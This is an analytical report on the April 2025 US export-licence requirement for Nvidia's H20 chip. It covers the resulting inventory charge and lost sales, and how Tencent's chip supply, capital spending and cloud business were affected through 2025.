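# The April 2025 US licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip and its effect on Tencent's supply

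## The H20 chip and the licence requirement of April 2025

The H20 is a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres that the American company Nvidia designed for customers in China. GPUs are the chips that companies use most to train and run AI models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia stopped shipping the chip there, and Chinese customers did not receive chips they had ordered. The company reported a charge of $4.5 billion in its results for the quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

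One of those customers was Tencent, the Shenzhen company that runs the messaging app WeChat, a very large video-game business, an advertising business and a cloud service. Tencent also develops its own AI models, called Hunyuan. It needs AI chips to build those models, run them in its apps and advertising systems, and rent computing power to cloud customers.

### Why Nvidia built the H20

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer passes a huge amount of text through the model and keeps adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a short word or part of one), and the chip reads the weights again for each new token.

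The two relevant properties of a chip are its computing speed, measured in teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second), and its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move to and from its memory each second. Computing speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, as the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

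US export limits originally targeted computing speed. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 GPUs. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A year later, BIS closed that gap with a new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revised limits were based on a chip's total processing performance (a measure of how much arithmetic it can do) and its performance density (that figure relative to the chip's area), and did not include memory bandwidth.

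Nvidia had a replacement ready within weeks. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that the company already had samples of the H20 and had designed it to be right at the new limits on both measures. They also wrote that one of Nvidia's new China chips was more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, and IFP and others have since repeated that figure for the H20.

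The specifications show how the H20 could outperform the H100 despite its much lower computing speed. The H20 figures below come from LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), an engineering report on the H20 clusters at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. The H100 figures come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) and Nvidia's specification page. Nvidia's headline computing speeds assume a shortcut called sparsity, so they are halved here for comparison.

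| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed, 16-bit numbers | 148 teraflops | about 990 teraflops |
| Computing speed, 8-bit numbers | 296 teraflops | about 1,980 teraflops |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed, but its memory bandwidth is 19% higher.

### What bandwidth does for inference

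A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 70 GB. To write one token for one user, the chip must read all 70 GB from its memory. An H20 reads 4.0 TB per second, so it can write at most 57 tokens a second (4,000 divided by 70). The limit for an H100, which reads 3.35 TB per second, is about 48.

Generating 57 tokens a second requires about 8 teraflops, because each weight is used in roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. That is less than 3% of the H20's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, so arithmetic speed hardly limits the rate, and the H100's extra speed would go unused.

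These are upper limits, and real chips can fall well short of them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured an H100 reaching only 27% of its peak bandwidth while serving one user at a time with models of 7 to 8 billion weights.

The example also leaves out batching, which commercial services use to handle many users at once. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to compute the next token for everyone in the batch. Each additional user adds arithmetic without requiring the chip to read the weights again, so at some batch size computing speed becomes the bottleneck. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) puts this crossover at about 74 operations per byte read for the H20 and about 590 for the H100. With the 70 GB model, at two operations per byte for each user, the H20 would reach that point at around 37 users and the H100 at around 295. Beyond about 295 users, the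 H100 could produce nearly seven times as many tokens in total.

In practice the H20 does better than this simple count suggests, because the chip must also store and reread the text of every user's conversation, which also takes bandwidth. For a model of the type made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, *Think Before You Grid-Search* finds that writing answers at realistic batch sizes stays below the H20's crossover. Engineers were still tuning the chip for new models in August 2026. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 4,670 output tokens a second per server, with each user receiving a token about every 27 milliseconds. At that rate, a server is writing about 128 answers at once.

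The H20 is slow at processing long prompts. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything, and the chip works through those tokens together, so it does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it reads. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would require about 1,400 trillion operations from the 70 GB model. At full theoretical speed, that takes an H20 nearly five seconds and an H100 about 0.7 seconds. Training also requires a lot of arithmetic per byte, so the H20 is poorly suited to it, though companies can compensate by using more chips.

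### The government's notice to Nvidia

The main public record of the requirement is Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing that US-listed companies use to disclose important events to investors. According to the filing, the US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that H20 exports to China now required a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would stay in force "for the indefinite future". Nvidia signed the filing and disclosed the requirement publicly on 15 April. The company had no time to sell its H20 inventory before the requirement took effect. On its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that May, it told investors that the new controls came without a grace period and that the H20 had no market outside China.

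The requirement covered exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the countries in the regulations' group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. It also covered companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in any of those places, so Tencent could not avoid it by taking delivery at a data centre abroad. Besides the H20, it applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. The October 2023 limits had not restricted bandwidth, the quality that made the H20 useful. Because the new requirement did, Nvidia could not avoid it by slowing the chip's arithmetic further.

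Nvidia's American competitor AMD also needed a licence to sell its MI308 chip to China. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that the new requirements applied to the H20, the MI308 and their equivalents, Nellis and Freifeld reported in the Reuters story *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. AMD expected to apply for licences but had no assurance of getting them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

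The only reason the government gave Nvidia was the risk that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. That wording suggests the government relied on section 744.23 of the US export regulations, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025). The section already required a licence from any exporter who knew that a chip was going into a Chinese supercomputer. Paragraph (b) also lets BIS notify an individual company that it needs a licence where BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" such a machine. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. BIS sends it privately and does not have to publish a rule or invite comments.

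Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach* (2025) states that BIS used such letters for the H20 and similar chips. *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025), which the law firm Miller & Chevalier wrote soon after the announcements, says only that BIS appeared to have done so. The firm thought BIS had probably chosen letters for their speed, to prevent Chinese companies from stockpiling chips while officials worked on a broader policy.

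The licence requirement appears to have stopped H20 exports for more than three months, as completely as a formal ban would have. Under section 744.23, BIS reviews most applications for China with a presumption of denial, although the section allows case-by-case review in some circumstances. BIS appears to have granted no H20 licence before the government changed course in July 2025. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) of 27 August, Nvidia told investors that officials had begun reviewing licences in late July and that some Chinese customers had received them "over the past few weeks". The Congressional Research Service dates the first approval to July in one place and to August in another, but reports none earlier.

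### The supercomputer allegation against Tencent

*The H20 Problem*, a paper IFP published shortly before news of the licence requirement broke, called on BIS to stop H20 shipments. It argued that the supercomputer risk had already come true and gave Tencent as an example. The Reuters story quoted its claim that Tencent had put H20s into a site where it trained a large AI model, and that this was "very likely in breach" of the rules on supercomputers.

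IFP's case starts from BIS's legal definition of a supercomputer, which is a system with at least 200 petaflops (200,000 teraflops) of single-precision computing speed, or 100 petaflops at double precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP put the H20's single-precision speed at 74 teraflops, so about 2,700 of the chips would reach the threshold. It estimated that they would fit into about 15,300 cubic feet.

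IFP then considered Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent's notes published with the model mention H20s, and its training reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. IFP calculated that a cluster just below the threshold would have needed four to nine months to train it, depending on how much of the chips' theoretical speed Tencent could use. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model, which IFP describes as about the same size, in less than two months. IFP thought Tencent had probably used a larger cluster rather than wait so long.

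The argument is reasonable but has several weaknesses. Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took, and IFP had no direct evidence of the cluster's size. The evidence on the type of chip is stronger but not conclusive. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, had found that Tencent's notes name the H20 as the chip used to train the model. They also checked the training code, but could only narrow the hardware down to a recent Nvidia data-centre GPU. IFP concedes that the instructions mentioning the H20 cover only fine-tuning, a shorter stage that adapts a model after its main training. In the body of its paper, IFP writes that Tencent "may have used" H20s, which is a much weaker claim than the sentence Reuters picked up.

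The threshold is also open to question. The 74 teraflops are the H20's speed in a reduced-precision format called TF32, but IFP lists 44 teraflops for ordinary 32-bit numbers. If the definition refers to the lower figure, a company could connect about 4,500 H20s without meeting the definition of a supercomputer. The same calculation then gives a training time of roughly two to five months, which is less implausible. The rule forbids people to export or transfer a chip when they know it is destined for a supercomputer, so a large cluster in Tencent's hands would not by itself establish who had broken the rule.

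The Reuters story included no comment from Tencent. IFP later added a note to its paper saying the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violate the supercomputer restrictions. Nvidia's filing refers to a risk rather than a violation, and it names no customer.

### The arguments over restricting the H20

Apart from Tencent's cluster, IFP argued that a chip weak at conventional training could still help a Chinese company build better models. Inference had played a small part in developing advanced models when BIS wrote its limits, but by 2025 developers were using it to generate training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The newest models also used large amounts of inference to reason before they answered. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, which IFP estimated at about 1.3 million chips,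 more than the whole stock already in China. IFP also argued that because Nvidia could sell everything it made, each H20 used manufacturing capacity that could have gone into chips for American buyers.

In an April 2025 letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also urged the Commerce Department to restrict the chip (ARI, 2025). In July, a group of former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations called the April decision "the right one" (Export Compliance Daily, *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision*, 2025).

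Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opened his remarks on the May earnings call with what Fortune (2025) described as sharp criticism of the new controls. He argued that the requirement shields Chinese chipmakers from American competition, because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Chinese suppliers, who then have the revenue to improve their products. In August, Fortune (2025) noted that Huang had long complained that export controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and freeze American companies out of the market.

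The strength of this argument depends on whether Chinese companies could make enough chips to fill the gap, and IFP thought they could not. In April it estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei had components for only around a million of them. In December, when the debate was about a stronger Nvidia chip, IFP estimated that China's 2025 output of AI chips was 1% to 4% of American production. If those estimates are right, American chips sold in China add to the country's supply and displace very few domestic chips. IFP also expected the Chinese government to maintain demand for domestic chips through procurement mandates, whatever the US government allowed.

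These figures are strong evidence against Huang's argument for 2025 and 2026, but weaker evidence against it in the longer term, since a company that cannot meet demand this year may still expand faster if its main competitor has to leave the market. Gupta and colleagues had raised a different objection before the requirement existed. They argued that controls based on hardware thresholds were futile because Hunyuan-Large proved that Chinese developers could train excellent models on chips the US permitted. IFP cited the same model as a sign that Tencent had broken the supercomputer rule, and wanted BIS to enforce the controls and extend them to inference chips. Better software lets a company do more with each chip, but serving a popular model to hundreds of millions of users still takes a great many chips.

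## Nvidia's inventory charge and the unfilled Chinese orders

When the US imposed the licence requirement on 9 April 2025, Nvidia was still filling a large backlog of H20 orders. It held stock for those orders and had promised to buy more from its suppliers. Because the requirement allowed no grace period and Nvidia saw no other market for the chip, it wrote down both the stock and the purchase commitments.

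### How the $4.5 billion charge arose

Nvidia has to order parts and manufacturing capacity long before it delivers a chip. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, lead times have sometimes exceeded twelve months. The company may also place component orders that it cannot cancel, so it still has to pay for them if demand disappears.

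A company normally values its inventory at what it paid. If it no longer expects to recover that amount by selling the goods, it lowers the value and immediately records the difference as an expense. Nvidia does the same for goods it has committed to buy but no longer needs.

Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report it filed on 28 May, divides the $4.5 billion H20 charge into about $1.9 billion for inventory that Nvidia already held and about $2.6 billion for purchase commitments. More than half of the charge was therefore for goods that Nvidia had not yet received.

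In its filing of 15 April, Nvidia forecast a charge of up to $5.5 billion. The final charge was lower, at $4.538 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. The H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, so some of its parts may have suited other products.

Nvidia (2025) reported an adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold, of 61.0% for the quarter from 27 January to 27 April. Without the charge, it would have been 71.3%. The difference of 10.3 percentage points is the $4.538 billion charge as a share of the quarter's $44.062 billion revenue. Adjusted net income was $19.9 billion, but would have been $23.6 billion without the charge. Revenue was still 69% higher than a year earlier.

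### The sales Nvidia lost

The charge records what Nvidia spent on goods it could not use. It does not include the money that customers would have paid for them. Nvidia gave three separate figures for H20 revenue:

- It sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter before the requirement took effect.
- It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth in the rest of that quarter.
- Its revenue forecast for the next quarter, $45 billion, was about $8 billion lower than it would otherwise have been.

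The lost sales for the two quarters come to about $10.5 billion. Adding the $4.5 billion charge would count some of the loss twice. Suppose a chip costs $4,000 to make and sells for $12,000. Nvidia makes $8,000 if it sells the chip and loses $4,000 if it writes the chip off. The difference is $12,000, which equals the sale price and already includes the write-off.

Deliveries appear to have been about to speed up. Nvidia sold about $450 million of H20s a week between 27 January and 9 April. The $2.5 billion it could not ship would have gone out in the last two and a half weeks of the quarter, at nearly $1 billion a week.

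Nvidia booked the $4.6 billion as revenue. The other two figures are management's estimates of what would have happened without the requirement, and Nvidia was campaigning against the controls at the time. However, press reports about the Chinese orders suggest losses of a similar size.

### The reported orders

In early April 2025, shortly before the licence requirement, the technology news site The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the transactions and named TikTok's owner ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the buyers. Nvidia declined to comment, and the three Chinese companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to techpartner.news' *Chinese firms order US$16 billion worth of new Nvidia chips* (2025). H3C, a large Chinese server maker,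 had warned in March of a possible H20 shortage.

After the requirement, Nikkei Asia published a second account, which KrASIA republished. One person told Nikkei Asia that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked Nvidia for around one million H20s in total, ideally by the end of May. Another source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion and said that chips worth several billion dollars had arrived before the requirement stopped deliveries. Nvidia again declined to comment, and the three companies did not respond.

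Dividing $12 billion by one million chips gives a price of about $12,000 each. This is a rough check, since the two numbers came from different people and neither was exact. IFP's earlier estimate that $16 billion would buy about 1.3 million H20s implies almost the same price, although IFP may have assumed a similar price to begin with. The table uses $12,000 to convert all the reported amounts into numbers of chips.

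| | Value | Chips at $12,000 each | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s sold from 27 January to 9 April | $4.6 billion | 380,000 | Nvidia |
| Unshipped in the rest of the quarter | $2.5 billion | 210,000 | Nvidia |
| Missing from the forecast for May to July | $8.0 billion | 670,000 | Nvidia |
| Orders from Chinese companies, January to March | at least $16 billion | 1.3 million | The Information |
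| Rush orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | more than $12 billion | 1 million | KrASIA |

Nvidia's three figures add up to $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion in reported orders. The $4.6 billion in sales also fits the claim that several billion dollars' worth of chips arrived in time. This makes the reports more credible, but the figures measure different things and need not match exactly. An order becomes revenue only when Nvidia delivers, and the $8 billion is a forecast that could include orders customers had yet to place. Nvidia's quarter also began and ended almost four weeks later than the calendar quarter. The $16 billion may also include buyers other than the three in Nikkei Asia's account, or orders that were not urgent.

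The orders were larger than the buyers' immediate needs. One million H20s was roughly a year's supply for the three companies, according to Nikkei Asia, and they had begun preparing in 2024 for a possible cut-off. An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba's cloud business said both customers were calm after the requirement and had not changed their plans for new data centres. But demand was rising quickly. Tencent had begun adding DeepSeek's model to WeChat in February, which greatly increased its need for computing power.

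### Tencent's share

None of these reports gives a separate figure for Tencent's orders or deliveries, and neither do Nvidia's filings. The company identifies its largest direct customers only by letter, and many of its direct customers are server makers and distributors that sell on to companies such as Tencent.

If the three companies had split the million chips equally, Tencent would have asked for about 330,000. Its actual share may have been smaller, because two of Nikkei Asia's sources described ByteDance as one of the most aggressive buyers. It is also unclear how Nvidia divided its deliveries before 9 April among its customers, so Tencent could have received most of what it ordered or very little.

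The only reported purchase with a figure for Tencent alone was from ByteDance rather than Nvidia. In April 2025 the Chinese business outlet Caijing, citing unnamed sources, reported that Tencent had bought about 2 billion yuan worth of GPUs from ByteDance, mainly H20s. The South China Morning Post covered the report in Chen's story *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. Tencent reportedly wanted the chips for AI development, including its chatbot Yuanbao, and Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, had reportedly bought GPUs from ByteDance for similar reasons. ByteDance called the information "untrue".

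At the exchange rate in Chen's story, 2 billion yuan was about $274 million, enough for roughly 23,000 H20s at $12,000 each. The number could be lower if ByteDance charged more than Nvidia. Even 23,000 chips would be about 7% of an equal share of the million.

The reported purchase took place in the first quarter of 2025, before the licence requirement, so Tencent cannot have made it in response. If the report is accurate, it suggests that Tencent was already short of chips while Nvidia could still sell it the H20. Tencent may also have bought the chips as a precaution, as other companies were doing.

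ByteDance may have rented computing capacity to Tencent rather than sold it chips. According to Chen, Caijing also reported that ByteDance offers less than 10% of its computing power for sale through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Cloud businesses usually rent out computing time and keep the chips.

Caijing put ByteDance's supposed stockpile at about 100 billion yuan, or $13.7 billion, but that figure probably includes other chips or orders that Nvidia had not delivered. It is hard to believe for H20s alone, since it would amount to more than 1.1 million chips at $12,000 each. Nvidia's revenue from China for all its products was $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, and its H20 sales in the following quarter were $4.6 billion. ByteDance would have had to account for more than 60% of those two amounts combined.

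### What happened to the unsold H20s

Chinese customers received no H20s from Nvidia in the quarter to 27 July 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported about $650 million in H20 sales to a customer outside China for that quarter, although it had told investors in May that the chip had no market outside China. The sale was small compared with the $10.5 billion in lost revenue, so the May statement was strictly wrong but broadly right about the scale of demand.

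Nvidia had included the cost of some of these chips in the April charge. When it sold them, it reversed $180 million of that cost, which added about 0.4 percentage points to its gross margin for the quarter. If the $180 million was the full cost of the chips, they cost Nvidia about 28% of their sale price. This would help explain why the lost sales were much larger than the $4.5 billion charge.

The US government had changed course by then, and in August it granted licences for some Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that H20 revenue could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*). Nvidia left this possible revenue out of its forecast.

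Actual H20 sales were about $50 million. Kress said large purchase orders never came, which she blamed on geopolitical tensions and growing competition in China, according to a November summary by the market research firm TrendForce. Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's next quarterly report gives the same total for all H20 sales under the new licences up to that point.

In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia put its total H20 sales under the licences at about $60 million. At $12,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips for all its licensed Chinese customers. Even if Tencent had received all of them, they would have covered very little of an order for hundreds of thousands. The licences did not get Chinese companies the chips they had ordered before April.

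With the $650 million sale outside China, these reported H20 sales after the charge total about $710 million, less than 7% of the revenue Nvidia said it had lost.

The charge had a smaller effect on Nvidia's full-year results, equalling 2.1% of annual revenue of $215.9 billion. Gross margin fell by 3.9 percentage points, from 75.0% to 71.1%. Inventory write-downs explain little of that fall, because Nvidia had also written down stock the year before, and their net effect on margin grew only from 2.3 to 2.6 points. The company attributed the lower margin to its move from Hopper systems to complete data-centre systems built around its newer Blackwell chips, as well as to the H20 charge.

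Nvidia's later accounts need some caution. In December 2026 the company missed the deadline for its report on the quarter to October, its first such miss since 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reported that Nvidia had disclosed weaknesses in its internal controls and that its auditor PwC's opinion on those controls no longer holds. Nvidia attributed the problem to the tone set by senior managers and their failure to report relationships as company policy requires, neither of which has an obvious connection with how it valued its H20 inventory.

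## Tencent's statements and spending in 2025

Tencent entered 2025 planning to spend more on AI. On 19 March, three weeks before the licence requirement, its president, Martin Lau, told reporters that capital expenditure (capex) would rise to a "low teens" percentage of revenue, as RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates* (2025) reported. It was 12% in 2024. Tencent's capex is mainly spending on computer equipment, software, data centres, land and offices, so it is a rough guide to how many chips the company buys.

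Tencent's capital expenditure had already more than tripled in 2024, from $3.4 billion to $10.7 billion, and the company booked almost half of the year's total in the fourth quarter. It bought more AI chips that quarter to meet growing demand, and executives expected the purchases to speed up cloud revenue growth, according to Fortune's *Tencent quickens AI spending after sales grew fastest since 2023* (2025).

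### Lau's answer in May

On 14 May, Tencent held its first earnings call after the licence requirement. Kenneth Fong, an analyst at UBS, asked how the requirement would affect capital spending, AI development and product launches. Lau's reply, in Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), was the company's fullest public explanation that year of how it would cope with the requirement.

Lau said that Tencent had a "pretty strong stockpile" of chips. He said it would use them first for advertising and content recommendation, where they brought in money immediately, and then to train its language models. He did not say how large the stockpile was, but Tencent's accounts show heavy spending just before the licence requirement. Its capital expenditure was about 64 billion yuan in the six months to the end of March 2025, 41% of its total for 2024 and 2025 together.

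Training needs the more powerful chips. Lau argued that Tencent could manage with those it had because it no longer believed that better models require ever larger training clusters, a view he attributed to American technology companies. He said that smaller clusters were producing very good results and that post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training, could still improve models a lot. He expected the existing high-end chips to last for "a few more generations" of models.

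This is plausible, but Lau did not say how long a generation lasts or how good the models would be. Post-training also uses many chips, since it often involves reinforcement learning, which requires a lot of inference. A company that relies more on post-training can therefore use a smaller training cluster and still need as many chips overall.

Lau expected inference to be the larger need. More people were using Tencent's AI products, and reasoning models use many more tokens than simpler models to answer complicated questions. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, use more still. Lau planned to meet this demand with more efficient software and with smaller models for simple jobs. Tencent could also use other chips that it could legally import or buy in China, including ASICs, which are designed for a narrow type of work. Lau wanted the company to spend more time on software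 "rather than just force buying GPUs".

### How far efficiency could stretch the chips

Lau said that doubling inference efficiency would in effect double the capacity of Tencent's GPUs. That is correct if the workload stays the same, but he had just explained why it would grow. The number of chips needed for inference depends on the growth in tokens divided by the gain in efficiency. If demand for tokens grows fivefold and efficiency doubles, Tencent needs 2.5 times as many chips. With doubled efficiency, its existing chips are enough only if demand no more than doubles.

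The gain also applies only to the chips that run inference, not to those Tencent uses for training. If inference chips make up 60% of the total, doubling their efficiency is like adding 60% more chips.

Using smaller models would further reduce the number of chips needed, since a model with a tenth of the weights needs about a tenth of the computation per token. If Tencent moved half of its tokens to such a model, the average computation per token would fall by 45%. If software efficiency also doubled, each chip could generate about 3.6 times as many tokens, and fivefold growth in demand would require only 1.4 times as many chips.

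These numbers are illustrative because Lau gave no figures for Tencent's token growth or the efficiency it had already gained. They suggest that his plan could delay the need for more inference chips, perhaps by a year or more if demand grew slowly. It could not remove that need if reasoning models and agents became as popular as he expected.

### The US reversal and Beijing's order

In July 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would allow H20 sales to China again. In August officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from those sales, and Nvidia reported this to investors later that month. The payment would have reduced Nvidia's profit on each sale, but it did not prevent Tencent from buying.

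By then, China's internet regulator had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other companies to suspend their purchases of Nvidia chips, according to Liu (2025), in *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns*. Liu's story appeared on 12 August and dated the order to the previous two weeks, so the order came just as US officials were starting to review licences.

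Tencent held its next earnings call a day later. William Packer, an analyst at BNP, asked about the company's options for buying chips under the new rules. In the *TCEHY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Lau replied that Tencent did not have "a definitive answer on the import situation yet" and was waiting for the outcome of talks between the two governments. He did not mention an order from the Chinese regulator. He said Tencent had enough chips to train and keep upgrading its models, and "many options" for inference chips. It had not revised its capex target for the year.

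Lau's tone had changed little since May, but he no longer said how many generations of models the training chips would cover, and he did not name the options for inference.

### Capex and the shortfall

The table shows the capex Tencent booked in each quarter. The first-half figures come from its earnings calls, and the second-half figures come from its annual results, published on 18 March 2026 (Tencent, 2026).

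| 2025 | Capex (billion yuan) | Revenue (billion yuan) | Capex as share of revenue | Capex change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 27.5 | 180.0 | 15.3% | +91% |
| April to June | 19.1 | 184.5 | 10.4% | +119% |
| July to September | 13.0 | 192.9 | 6.7% | −24% |
| October to December | 19.6 | 194.4 | 10.1% | −46% |
| Full year | 79.2 | 751.8 | 10.5% | +3% |

Tencent's capex was 12.8% of revenue in the first half, in line with the March guidance. It fell to 8.4% in the second half, so the whole shortfall arose after June.

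On Tencent's 13 November call, chief financial officer John Lo said that capex for 2025 would be below the guided range but above the 2024 amount, according to the transcript from Tencent (2025). Alex Yao of JPMorgan asked whether the reason was the supply of AI chips, a new investment strategy or lower expectations for token use. The company answered that it was "a change in terms of the AI chip availability" and ruled out the other explanations. GMT8 Press (2025) attributes that answer to Lau.

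The size of the shortfall depends on what "low teens" meant. At 13% of actual revenue, Tencent would have spent 97.7 billion yuan, which is 18.5 billion more than it did. At 12% the shortfall is 11 billion yuan, and at 14% it is 26 billion. Tencent may also have planned for revenue to grow more slowly than the 14% it achieved. If it had budgeted for 10% growth, the shortfall at the 13% spending rate would be about 15 billion yuan.

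At about 7.1 yuan to the dollar, 18.5 billion yuan is $2.6 billion. That would have bought roughly 220,000 H20s at $12,000 each, if Tencent had spent all of it on chips. The real number would be lower, because Tencent also had to pay for servers, networks and buildings.

About a third of the third-quarter drop in capex was unrelated to chips. Tencent divides its capex into operating capex, which includes GPUs and servers, and non-operating capex, such as land and construction. Operating capex fell by 18% from a year earlier to 12 billion yuan, which Lo attributed mainly to "supply chain changes". Non-operating capex fell by 59% to 1 billion yuan because Tencent had spent more on construction the year before.

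Tencent's capital expenditure fell 46% year on year in the fourth quarter of 2025, but the fall looks worse than it was because spending a year earlier had been exceptionally high, at 36.6 billion yuan. Spending rose by half from the third quarter.

### Booked capex and cash paid

Tencent booked about 13 billion yuan of capex in the third quarter but paid out about 20 billion. When an analyst asked about the difference on the November call, Lo said that Tencent books spending on servers before it pays for them, and that suppliers usually give it 60 days' credit. If a server arrived in mid-June, Tencent would count it in second-quarter capex and pay for it in mid-August.

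The payment delay accounts for much of the gap between Tencent's payments and its booked capex. With 60 days' credit, payments between July and September would cover deliveries from early May to the end of July. If deliveries were spread evenly within each quarter, Tencent would have paid about 17 billion yuan in the third quarter. The payment figure was high because it included much of the second quarter's larger capex, so it does not mean that Tencent received more chips than its booked capex would account for.

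The same calculation works less well for the fourth quarter. It gives payments of about 15 billion yuan, but Tencent paid 22.4 billion, according to its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). Much of the equipment may have arrived early in the quarter, or Tencent may have paid some suppliers in advance.

Property, plant and equipment on Tencent's balance sheet rose from 80.2 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to 149.9 billion at the end of 2025, after depreciation. Long-term prepayments, deposits and similar assets fell by 18.3 billion yuan over the same period. Tencent could have been receiving equipment it had paid for earlier, perhaps during its buying in late 2024. The property figure includes buildings as well as servers, but the increase makes it unlikely that Tencent's computing capacity stopped growing in 2025. The company was adding capacity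 more slowly than it had planned.

### Enough chips for Tencent, too few for its cloud customers

On the November call, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked whether Tencent was investing too cautiously and might lose the market for AI applications to competitors. Lau replied that Tencent had enough GPUs for internal use. He later said that cloud revenue would be growing faster if chips were not in short supply. The machine-made transcript attributes these answers to the wrong speakers, one of them an analyst, but Sun attributes both to Lau in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*.

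The two claims are compatible because Tencent serves its own products first and rents out what is left. Suppose it has 100 units of computing capacity, its own products need 80, and cloud customers want 40. Its products get all they need, but customers get only 20 units, half of what they want. If its products then need 90, the capacity left for customers halves to 10.

Tencent had described this order of priority on a call in May, when it said that renting out GPUs was a lower priority while they were scarce. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said on the same call that limited GPU availability had constrained the cloud business's AI revenue in the first quarter. That quarter ended nine days before the licence requirement, so the requirement cannot have caused the shortage, although it probably made it last longer.

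It is harder to judge whether Tencent had enough chips for its own use, because a company can get by with fewer chips by delaying a feature or using a smaller model, and users may never know. In May, Tencent said it was going "full speed" to generate demand for its AI products and would consider slowing down only if demand exceeded what its GPUs could handle, which had not happened. By November it had integrated its chatbot Yuanbao more deeply into WeChat, but was still at an early stage with the agents that would need the most inference.

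The results do not suggest that the shortage badly harmed the businesses that had priority for chips. Advertising revenue grew by 20% in each of the first two quarters and by 21% in the third. Morningstar saw this acceleration, despite the limits on GPU purchases, as a reason to worry less that US restrictions would derail Tencent's AI plans. About half of the third quarter's growth came from higher prices per ad view, which Tencent attributed mainly to AI and to ads that lead to purchases within its own apps. Growth slowed to 17% in the fourth quarter, but Tencent did not blame the chip shortage.

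The cloud business also kept growing. In August, Tencent reported higher revenue from GPU rental and from selling access to AI models. Mitchell said Tencent would rent out more GPUs if it had enough, but that its cloud strategy did not depend on them because it also sold storage, databases and ordinary computing. Revenue from business services, which includes the cloud and fees from online shops, grew by 22% in the fourth quarter, faster than earlier in the year. Tencent never said how much more revenue it would have earned with more chips.

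### Why Tencent spent less than planned

A lack of money did not cause the estimated shortfall. Tencent generated 182.6 billion yuan of free cash flow in 2025, about ten times that amount, and spent around HK$80 billion buying back its own shares.

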